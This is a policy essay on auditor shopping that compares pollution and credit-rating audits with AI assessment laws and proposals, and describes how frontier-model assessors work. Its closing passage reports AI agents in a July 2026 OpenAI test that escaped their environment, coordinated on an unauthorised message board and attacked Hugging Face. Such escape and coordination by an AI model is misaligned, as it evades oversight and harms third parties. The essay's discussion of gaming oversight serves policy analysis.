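Gujarat adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a funder of the study, reports that the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The regulator then had to wait for the court's approval, and the first two measures took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials cannot choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. In 2019 the regulator was still reviewing audit reports in the office and had not started on-site back-checks.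 Officials gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suspected a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

The approved changes didn't include the accuracy bonus either. Gujarat's system is therefore closer to the trial's first year without the back-checks, and nobody has shown that this version produces honest reports.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but had not adopted it by 2019. Neither had an existing system of outside audits to reform. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules are not entirely consistent, because an auditor's listed duties also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the business under audit. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules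 for letting a government officer's report override the auditor's and for not requiring audits to be published, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice lenient ones.

### Laboratory evidence on choice and unintended bias

An alternative to random assignment is to let the people who rely on the report choose the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested this in laboratory markets, where they could vary who chose the auditor and observe violations of independence directly. Violations fell significantly when investors, rather than managers, hired and fired the auditor. An auditor who wants to keep the work then has a reason to please the people a false report would hurt. In practice, few investors in a large company would study an auditor's record before voting, so managers might regain much of their influence by recommending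 an auditor.

Changing who hires the auditor may also change what the auditor believes. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that they worked for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second, though there was no real client or fee. The auditors had good reason to be cautious, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

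Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, tested whether people could set such a bias aside. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. Afterwards, each agent gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

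Some of these agents received a flat fee of $9, some shared in their client's gains and some could win future business from the client. The form of payment did not significantly affect the private bias. In the second experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and there was still a gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased than those who did, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 56 agents in each experiment, divided among six conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment or acquaintance.

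The researchers had assigned the clients, so these agents became biased without anyone shopping for them. An assigned auditor would not necessarily be equally biased, because the agents' job was to help one side of a negotiation. Still, the result suggests that an assessor should answer to the overseer or the public, since a flat fee is of limited help if the assessor still sees the developer as the party it serves. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

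Gujarat's auditors probably knew they were reporting measurements they had not taken, and better incentives corrected most of the false reporting within two years. An assessor who sincerely underrates a danger is harder to correct, because the threat of punishment does little to change a judgment that already seems honest to the person making it.

### Assignment for US credit ratings

While the Gujarat trial was still running, American legislators came close to requiring that credit rating agencies be assigned to issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, as HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals* reported. A new board would choose the agency to give the first rating to each structured finance product (a security, such as a CDO, backed by a pool of loans or other assets). According to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating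 Agency Board*, the board would have to consider several methods, including a lottery and rotation, and issuers could not request a particular agency.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, contained a weaker version in section 939F. The SEC first had to study the idea. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code then required it to set up a system that stopped issuers from choosing their rater, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, says the SEC had to adopt the assignment system unless it found that an alternative would better serve the public and investors. The section set no deadline for that decision.

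One of several objections came from the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, which complained that a government-backed board would replace the agencies' independent judgment. The left-leaning think tank CEPR (2013) replied that the government already decided which agencies' ratings counted for official purposes. The board would also have chosen only the agency, and the agency would still have decided the rating.

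Another worry was that the board might assign an agency that didn't understand the product. CEPR (2015) asked why a bank would sell a bond that a professional at a major rating agency couldn't understand. That is a fair question about ordinary bonds, but specialists vary in competence. A board could address this by drawing only from agencies qualified for each type of product, although a short list would make the draw more predictable.

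SFA (2021), a trade association for the securitisation industry, argued that having a board assign work to rating agencies would replace one conflict of interest with another and might make the agencies' service worse. Both objections have some merit. An agency that depends on the board for work has a reason to please it, and industry lobbyists need to influence only the board. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well, unless the board gives more work to agencies whose ratings prove accurate.

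The SEC's staff reported in December 2012, more than two years after the law passed. According to Orrick, another law firm, they examined three options: assignment, other ways of paying agencies, and changes to an existing rule that let agencies the issuer had not hired get the information needed to rate a product. The staff recommended holding a roundtable next. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described this as a call for more research before a decision.

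Before the roundtable, two House committee chairmen pressed the SEC to finish a different reform, removing references to credit ratings from federal rules (Hamilton, 2013). Removing these references would give issuers less reason to shop for ratings that satisfy the rules without convincing investors.

After the roundtable met in May 2013, a panellist wrote in mathbabe's *Mr Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington* (2013) that the amendment "may be dead", and that 20 thoughtful letters from its supporters could have produced a very different outcome. That may be optimistic, but it fits a common pattern in which the industry that would lose from a reform follows every stage of it, while the scattered investors who would gain do not. In 2021, 11 years after the Senate vote, the SEC had still not introduced assignment and SFA was still arguing against it.

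Nobody tried assignment under section 939F, so the section's history is not evidence that assignment fails. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, though South Korea's regulator has designated auditors for some companies.

### An AI version of assignment and pooled fees

A second team can check some AI assessments by repeating the measurement, as with a pollution reading. If an assessor reports that a set of jailbreaks got past a model's safeguards in 4% of attempts, the second team can run the same attempts on the same version of the model and see whether it gets a similar figure. But when an assessor judges that a model is unlikely to help someone cause a catastrophe, a second team can only offer another opinion. A year without a catastrophe would also reveal little about the assessor, since such failures are rare.

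An AI scheme modelled on the Gujarat trial could work as follows:

1. An overseer keeps a list of qualified assessors for each kind of work, such as biological risk, cyber risk or compliance with a developer's safety framework.
2. Developers pay a levy into a fund, which pays assessors a fee that covers the expected work, whatever they conclude.
3. When a developer is preparing a major model, the overseer draws an assessor at random from those on the list without a conflict of interest. The appointment lasts for several models, because learning how a developer works is expensive.
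4. The overseer sets the minimum scope and access, and receives the report at the same time as the developer.
5. A second team repeats some of the tests without warning and reaches its own conclusion about the main risks.
6. Part of the assessor's fee depends on the accuracy of the results that the second team can repeat.

The first four steps would make it much harder for a developer to shop for an assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has a lot to learn about its client, but longer terms also give the two more time to grow close. The small number of specialists is a more serious problem, since choosing an assessor at random helps little if only two teams can do the work and one used to employ the developer's safety staff.

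Scope shopping would remain possible if the overseer lacks the knowledge or power to demand full access. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution controls harder on the day. A developer could similarly give scheduled assessors a better-protected version of its model than the one its own staff use. Unannounced checks would help only if the second team could confirm which version it was testing.

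The back-check on judgments about catastrophic risk is the weakest part of the scheme, because disagreements are hard to interpret. If one team calls a risk acceptable and the other doesn't, no instrument can settle which was right. Agreement also proves little if both teams used the same tests. The cost of checking need not be an obstacle, because there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could commission a second opinion on every assessment.

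Paying assessors to agree with the second team could even make their assessments worse. Suppose 90% of models pose an acceptable risk and an honest team judges each one correctly 85% of the time. Two honest teams that make independent errors will agree about 75% of the time. An assessor that does no work and always answers "acceptable" will agree with an honest second team 78% of the time, so it would earn the larger bonus.

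An overseer could test assessors on models in which it has planted known flaws, much as the DVSA sends cars with planted defects to British garages. An assessor that misses the flaw or leaves it out of its report has clearly failed. But the test must look like a real assignment, which would be difficult to arrange when the assessor expects to interview the developer's staff and read its internal documents. Planted flaws also mainly test whether an assessor can find a problem and will report it, and are much less useful for testing whether it can judge how likely a real flaw is to cause a catastrophe.

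## What AI audit laws and proposals let developers choose

Under the main American schemes for auditing AI, developers would generally choose their own assessors, though some schemes limit them to approved organisations or send the results straight to the government. None appears to provide for assigning assessors at random, the method Gujarat's regulator now uses for polluting plants.

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California enacted two linked laws in September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that developers may use if they wish (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

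Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, would require the very largest developers to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

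The table compares the four schemes. A dash means the official summary of the Illinois act, or press accounts of the accord, mention no rule on the point.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers get an assessment? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, at least every six months | No, but six companies have promised one |
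| Who chooses the assessor? | — | The client | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer |
| Who pays? | — | The client may, but not by result | Not stated, presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Who learns of a bad result? | The public, at least in part | The client | The government and the developer at once, then the public in part | A committee of the developer's board |
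| Must the developer disclose a switch? | — | No | No | — |
| Who sees the unredacted report? | Law firms disagree about whether the state does | The client | The developer and the Department of Commerce, and the Attorney General on request | — |
| Who can remove the assessor from the market? | — | A state agency | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | — |
| Is the assessor liable for a bad assessment? | No private right to sue under the act | Under ordinary law | Almost never | Under ordinary law |

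### Illinois

Illinois requires developers to get an audit, under a bill that passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. This matters for auditor shopping because a client in a voluntary scheme can abandon an assessment that is going badly and tell nobody. But employers' patchy compliance with New York City's audit law for hiring software suggests that a legal duty may achieve little without enforcement.

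According to LegiScan, the act sets rules for auditors' access and for how developers report, keep and publish the results. Law firms' accounts differ on whether the state will receive the unredacted report. A developer may have good reasons to redact a trade secret or a security weakness, but an official who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether a redaction was necessary. The act also exempts certain information from the state's freedom of information law, which suggests that Illinois expects to hold sensitive material, but this could just as well be the incident reports that developers must file as unredacted audit reports.

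The FRONTIER Act shows how such a disagreement can arise. It would require a similar yearly audit. One clause has the developer send the government a redacted copy of the report, and another lets officials request the report, but only with the same redactions. But the bill's general rule on redactions requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. Lawyers relying on different clauses could disagree about whether the government must receive the unredacted report, and a developer would obviously prefer the reading that lets it withhold the redacted parts.

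### California

SB 813 expressly lets developers operate in California without hiring an IVO. Those that hire one may pay it a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out contingent fees like those in Bolton and colleagues' model. The client still has the leverage DeAngelo described, because the assessor hopes to be hired again.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers a much stronger reason to shop for a lenient certifier, because certification by any state-approved body would have brought the same legal protection. In one version, a developer could have used certification as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

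Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it, so a court can give more weight to a demanding audit than to a superficial one. The change gave developers less reason to shop for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to be audited at all, and a voluntary scheme has to attract clients.

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating IVOs and for suspending or removing them. It must consider whether an IVO has:

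- failed to follow appropriate standards
- misrepresented something important in its application, reports or disclosures
- had a conflict of interest that impaired its independence
- kept inadequate records
- behaved in a way that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- had lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these grounds directly concerns what later happens to the systems an IVO has assessed. The agency could treat a run of failures as evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't require it to collect information about them. An IVO's annual report has to cover its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It doesn't have to include the IVO's clients, how many of them failed its assessment, or which ones left. An agency relying on these reports would miss moves like Westwood's and Kaplan's to ACICS.

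The agency must also convene working groups on the standards, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will have less control than the colleges ACICS judged, because ACICS had to submit its standards to those colleges for approval, while here the agency makes the final decision. Including competitors should also make it harder for one company to get rules that suit only itself, but it won't help where all the companies want the same thing, such as a narrow audit.

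From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a client needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish would probably count. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon might not, in which case specialists such as METR could do much of their work without registering.

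The legislature weakened the bill's restrictions on moving between auditors and clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature removed the first ban. Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit, but they may do so as soon as they finish.

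The ban on auditing a recent employer is now narrower. A firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for what is being audited. A recruiter who just left a developer could therefore join its audit team, but a head of model security who left at the same time couldn't audit the security work for a year. This may be a sensible compromise in a field with so few specialists. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and if one breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

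AB 1405 also requires auditors to report anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, along with serious gaps in their access or evidence. This helps when a client agrees to a broad audit and then withholds documents, but not when the client negotiates a narrow audit at the start, because the auditor only has to report omissions from the agreed scope. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

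Some provisions would help an investigator after something goes wrong. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations. The agency can look into complaints and can remove a firm from the register, but only after giving the firm notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act would create two audits, a lighter one for large developers and a heavier one for very large developers, who would have to undergo both. A large developer is one that, over 36 months, takes in more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

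The lighter audit checks whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. The developer can hire any competent third party that has no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor doesn't need a licence. The fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer writes the framework, so it partly chooses the standard it is audited against. It can also change a commitment it has trouble keeping, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the value of passing an audit would depend largely on how demanding those requirements are.

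An IVO does the heavier audit and must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement. One IVO might put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a hundred thousand, and neither could prove the other wrong.

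An applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, measurements and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Letting IVOs try different approaches makes sense while nobody knows which works best. But the IVOs' opinions are then likely to vary widely, which lets developers shop for a favourable one, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. The Under Secretary could reduce this variation by setting detailed minimum requirements for assessments, but IVOs would then experiment less.

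The licensing rules in section 3(c) would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for independence. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had demonstrated their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Demonstrating this will be difficult for an organisation whose main customers are AI developers. An IVO that worked only for very large developers might not find enough of them in America to stay within the usual 10% or 15% limit on fees from one client.

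The bill's ban on paying auditors by result covers the lighter audits but doesn't appear in the section on IVOs, whose judgments matter more. The Department of Commerce could add a similar ban through its conflict-of-interest rules.

Developers could avoid some scrutiny by changing how they train their models. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it, even though training is becoming more efficient, as the bill notes. A developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model without exceeding the threshold could leave it out of both audits.

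### Reports, second opinions and switching

An IVO would report at least once every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Simultaneous delivery is the bill's best protection against shopping. A developer couldn't collect reports from several IVOs and submit only the most favorable, because the government would already have the others. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on the plan.

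The protection applies only to finished reports, and the bill does not stop an IVO from discussing its likely findings with the developer beforehand. The bill also has no rule on changing IVOs, whereas securities rules require American companies to report a change of auditor.

Suppose an IVO warns a developer, five months after its last report, that the next one will be damning, and the developer ends the contract and hires another IVO. If the new IVO gets its own six months to prepare a first report, the government could go 11 months without one and never learn what the first IVO had concluded. Officials would eventually notice the switch, because developers have to name their IVO after each assessment, but the developer would not have to explain it.

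Dismissing an IVO wouldn't hide every problem. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It must also correct an earlier report within seven days of deciding that its approval no longer holds. Serious but less urgent problems could still go unreported, and requiring departing IVOs to tell the Under Secretary why they left would mostly fix this.

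The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce an IVO's findings. Reproducing them would check the IVO's judgment as well as its measurements. The order could go to the developer, which would presumably choose who carried it out. It could also go directly to a licensed IVO, which would let the government pick an assessor the developer hadn't chosen. The bill doesn't specify how often extra assessments should happen or who would pay for them.

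### Losing a licence and escaping a lawsuit

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for misleading statements in its plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods or neglect of its legal duties. The Under Secretary would also have to act if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have adequate precautions. California's law has no such outcome-based ground. The FRONTIER Act's ground wouldn't require a disaster, since a second assessment could reveal the failure, but the long life of ACICS gives some reason to doubt that officials would use the power quickly.

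An IVO could save its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report the problems they find in writing. It may also encourage them to pad their reports with minor recommendations, in case one later serves as an excuse.

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over any loss caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and even gross negligence wouldn't meet it.

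If an IVO deliberately concealed a flaw and a cyberattack then caused $5 billion of property damage without injuring anyone, the property owners couldn't sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs to make material misrepresentations, but the civil penalties of up to $1 million a day in the same section apply only to developers. General criminal law on false statements to the government would still apply to a dishonest IVO.

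There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, because a small non-profit could never pay a billion-dollar judgment, insurers might refuse to cover it, and developers could end up with nobody to hire. But immunity removes damages from L, the loss an assessor expects if it is caught being lenient, and leaves mainly the loss of its licence and reputation. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would protect small assessors while keeping more of the deterrent.

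The bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads the federal government's audit office, to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market and how independent they are of the industry. These reports would give Congress some warning of problems in the market. The first might have little to describe, because it would be due a year after the bill became law, and developers wouldn't have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. Later reports would be more useful if they tracked which developers changed IVOs, but the bill doesn't specifically require that.

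### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The signatories of the White House accord promised to adopt internal controls, engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee at each company review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text raised the possibility of putting these steps into law later.

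In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under these deadlines, a company will hire its auditor about a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will apply. It could choose a firm that seems comfortable with the standards it has in mind, and it might also ask the firm to help write them. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, but no similar rule appears in the accounts of the accord.

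Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule favouring such firms, but this criticism and Desai's warning about what amounts to scope shopping are both sound.

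Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and has since called for binding rules. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

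People who use that phrase are usually concerned that rules will keep out smaller competitors. That concern is fair when a company that can easily afford audits proposes to make them compulsory. It is weaker when the rules apply only to companies as large as Anthropic, as the FRONTIER Act's heavier audit would. But thresholds can fall, and a start-up that expects to grow would have to plan for them.

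The proposal for resident evaluators risks the other kind of capture, because daily contact with the people they judge could make evaluators less impartial. Working inside a company could also help them notice things that a visitor would miss, and make them harder to mislead with a specially prepared demonstration. The risk of capture would depend largely on who employed them, how long they stayed at one company and whether the company could ask for a replacement.

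### A regulator that can run its own tests

The European Union's AI Act lets the regulator evaluate general-purpose AI models without relying on an evaluator the developer chose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to do this to check compliance when a developer's information is inadequate, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

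The Commission's evaluations are occasional checks, and they require enough skilled staff or outside experts. For routine outside testing, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it generally agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators and can skip outside testing if an early search finds nobody suitable. A developer that chooses a lenient evaluator still risks the Commission testing the same model and reaching a different conclusion.

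The AI Act deals more directly with auditor shopping in its rules for certain "high-risk" systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Where these rules require an outside assessment, the client can apply to any approved assessor (a "notified body") in any EU country, but must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about the approvals they refuse, suspend or withdraw.

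A client can still choose the notified body it expects to be most lenient, and it may escape notice if it withdraws its application before being refused. But it can't easily hide a series of refusals while it looks for a body that will approve its application. None of the American texts has an equivalent, although a register of refusals and abandoned audits would cost little to run because there are so few developers and assessors.

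### Private accreditation

Assessors can also obtain approval from private or semi-official accreditation bodies, which evaluate the assessors and not their clients. The relevant standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI.

A developer chooses and pays a certification firm, which audits the developer's management system. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification firm's competence and impartiality and watches some of its audits. Accreditation bodies in different countries review each other so that customers abroad will accept the certificates. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

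Accreditation should keep out wholly incompetent firms. The general rules for certification firms also bar them from certifying a management system they recently helped design, which addresses one of Desai's concerns. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risk. A developer can do all of this well and still release a dangerous model, so a certificate does not replace testing the model.

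Certification firms also pay the bodies that accredit them, which creates the same problem one level up. A firm that finds its accreditation body too strict may be able to apply to one in another country. Agreements between accreditation bodies partly restrict this. They also require a firm that takes over a client's certificate to review the last audit reports and ask why the client is moving. A client can avoid those questions by applying for a new certificate instead, but that costs more and takes longer.

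### Choosing between jurisdictions, and the case against state schemes

If Illinois's law applies to anyone who offers a model in the state, a developer that sells the same model everywhere can't escape it by moving its headquarters. But the developer may be able to choose which state's or country's audit to undergo. The Illinois act provides for "interoperability" with other regulatory systems, and California's SB 813 tells the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a client has obtained to meet substantially similar requirements.

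Accepting an audit because another government accepts it saves work, and it is harmless if the requirements are equally strict. If they aren't, the easiest scheme that the others recognise becomes the standard for all of them. A state that wanted to attract assessors could make its designation easy to get. California could prevent this by checking outside audits against its own criteria.

Technology companies have generally argued that the federal government should set the rules. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, for example, OpenAI sought federal protection from a patchwork of state laws. If several states required their own audits, a developer would have to answer similar questions repeatedly, and each new assessor with access to its secrets could leak them. The small pool of specialists would spend time on duplicate reports instead of new tests. States also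 lack the federal government's access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

These are good arguments for one strict federal audit instead of many state ones, but much weaker arguments for stopping the states before a federal audit exists. State laws can also serve as trials. Illinois's experience from 2028 would show whether compulsory audits find anything and whether developers switch auditors afterwards.

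The FRONTIER Act would largely give the industry what it wants on this point. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. This seems clearly to cover Illinois's audit requirement, though the word "new" makes it unclear whether laws already in force are included. California's laws might survive because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 places its duties on auditors.

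Illinois might not lose much, since the federal bill has a similar yearly audit, due within a year of enactment for companies that already qualify as large developers. A single federal licence would also stop IVOs from seeking licences in the most lenient state. But the Under Secretary's standards would then apply to the whole country, and if industry pressure weakened them, no state could require a stricter audit.

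## AI assessments so far: could developers shop?

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI. Assessments of frontier models are still voluntary, and developers and assessors settle the terms privately. There is no clear case of auditor shopping in either setting, but clients in both have had a lot of control over what assessors examined and what the public saw.

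### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must post the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum, but under a federal rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination and deserves investigation.

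For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. A follow-up survey of the employers turned up two more reports that the students had missed.

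Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, because a missing report may mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that it has nothing to report. They call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check.

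Employers that do get an audit can still exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it. They can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is why 20% of the impact ratios were missing from the posted reports. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

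The published results were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York. The 386 ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, so a few unusually fair tools could explain the favourable results, but the auditors' accounts make selective publication more likely.

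An employer with a bad result had good reason to hide it. The law's penalties reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 over a year, while rejected applicants could use a published ratio of 0.7 to support a much larger claim. Employers had less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because the city prescribes the formula and two honest auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. An employer gains more by choosing the data or withholding the report.

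The city did little to stop this. The responsible department relied on complaints, and New York's State Comptroller examined its first two years of enforcement in a December 2025 audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

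### Who assesses frontier models

Only a few organisations assess frontier models in depth. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, Apollo Research concentrates on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. For conventional computer security audits, however, developers can choose among many established firms.

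Most assessors get no more access than an ordinary customer. Those who can test a model before release rarely have more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. Brundage and colleagues also report that developers change models partway through a test, set very low usage limits, and often won't promise to keep the assessor's questions out of training. Training on those questions could spoil the next test. Contracts are usually confidential. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers in its reports without naming them, so the public would not notice if it replaced one.

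Many of these assessors are non-profits. METR gets most of its funding from donations and earns a small amount from advising the European Commission's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a large amount of free access to AI companies' models, for both research and assessments.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has since become more ambitious. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

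METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact confidential information, and any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's draft findings.

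METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. A careful assessor might leave out such claims anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because customers and insurers can't reward the safer developer if they don't know which one it is.

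### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. It also asked METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

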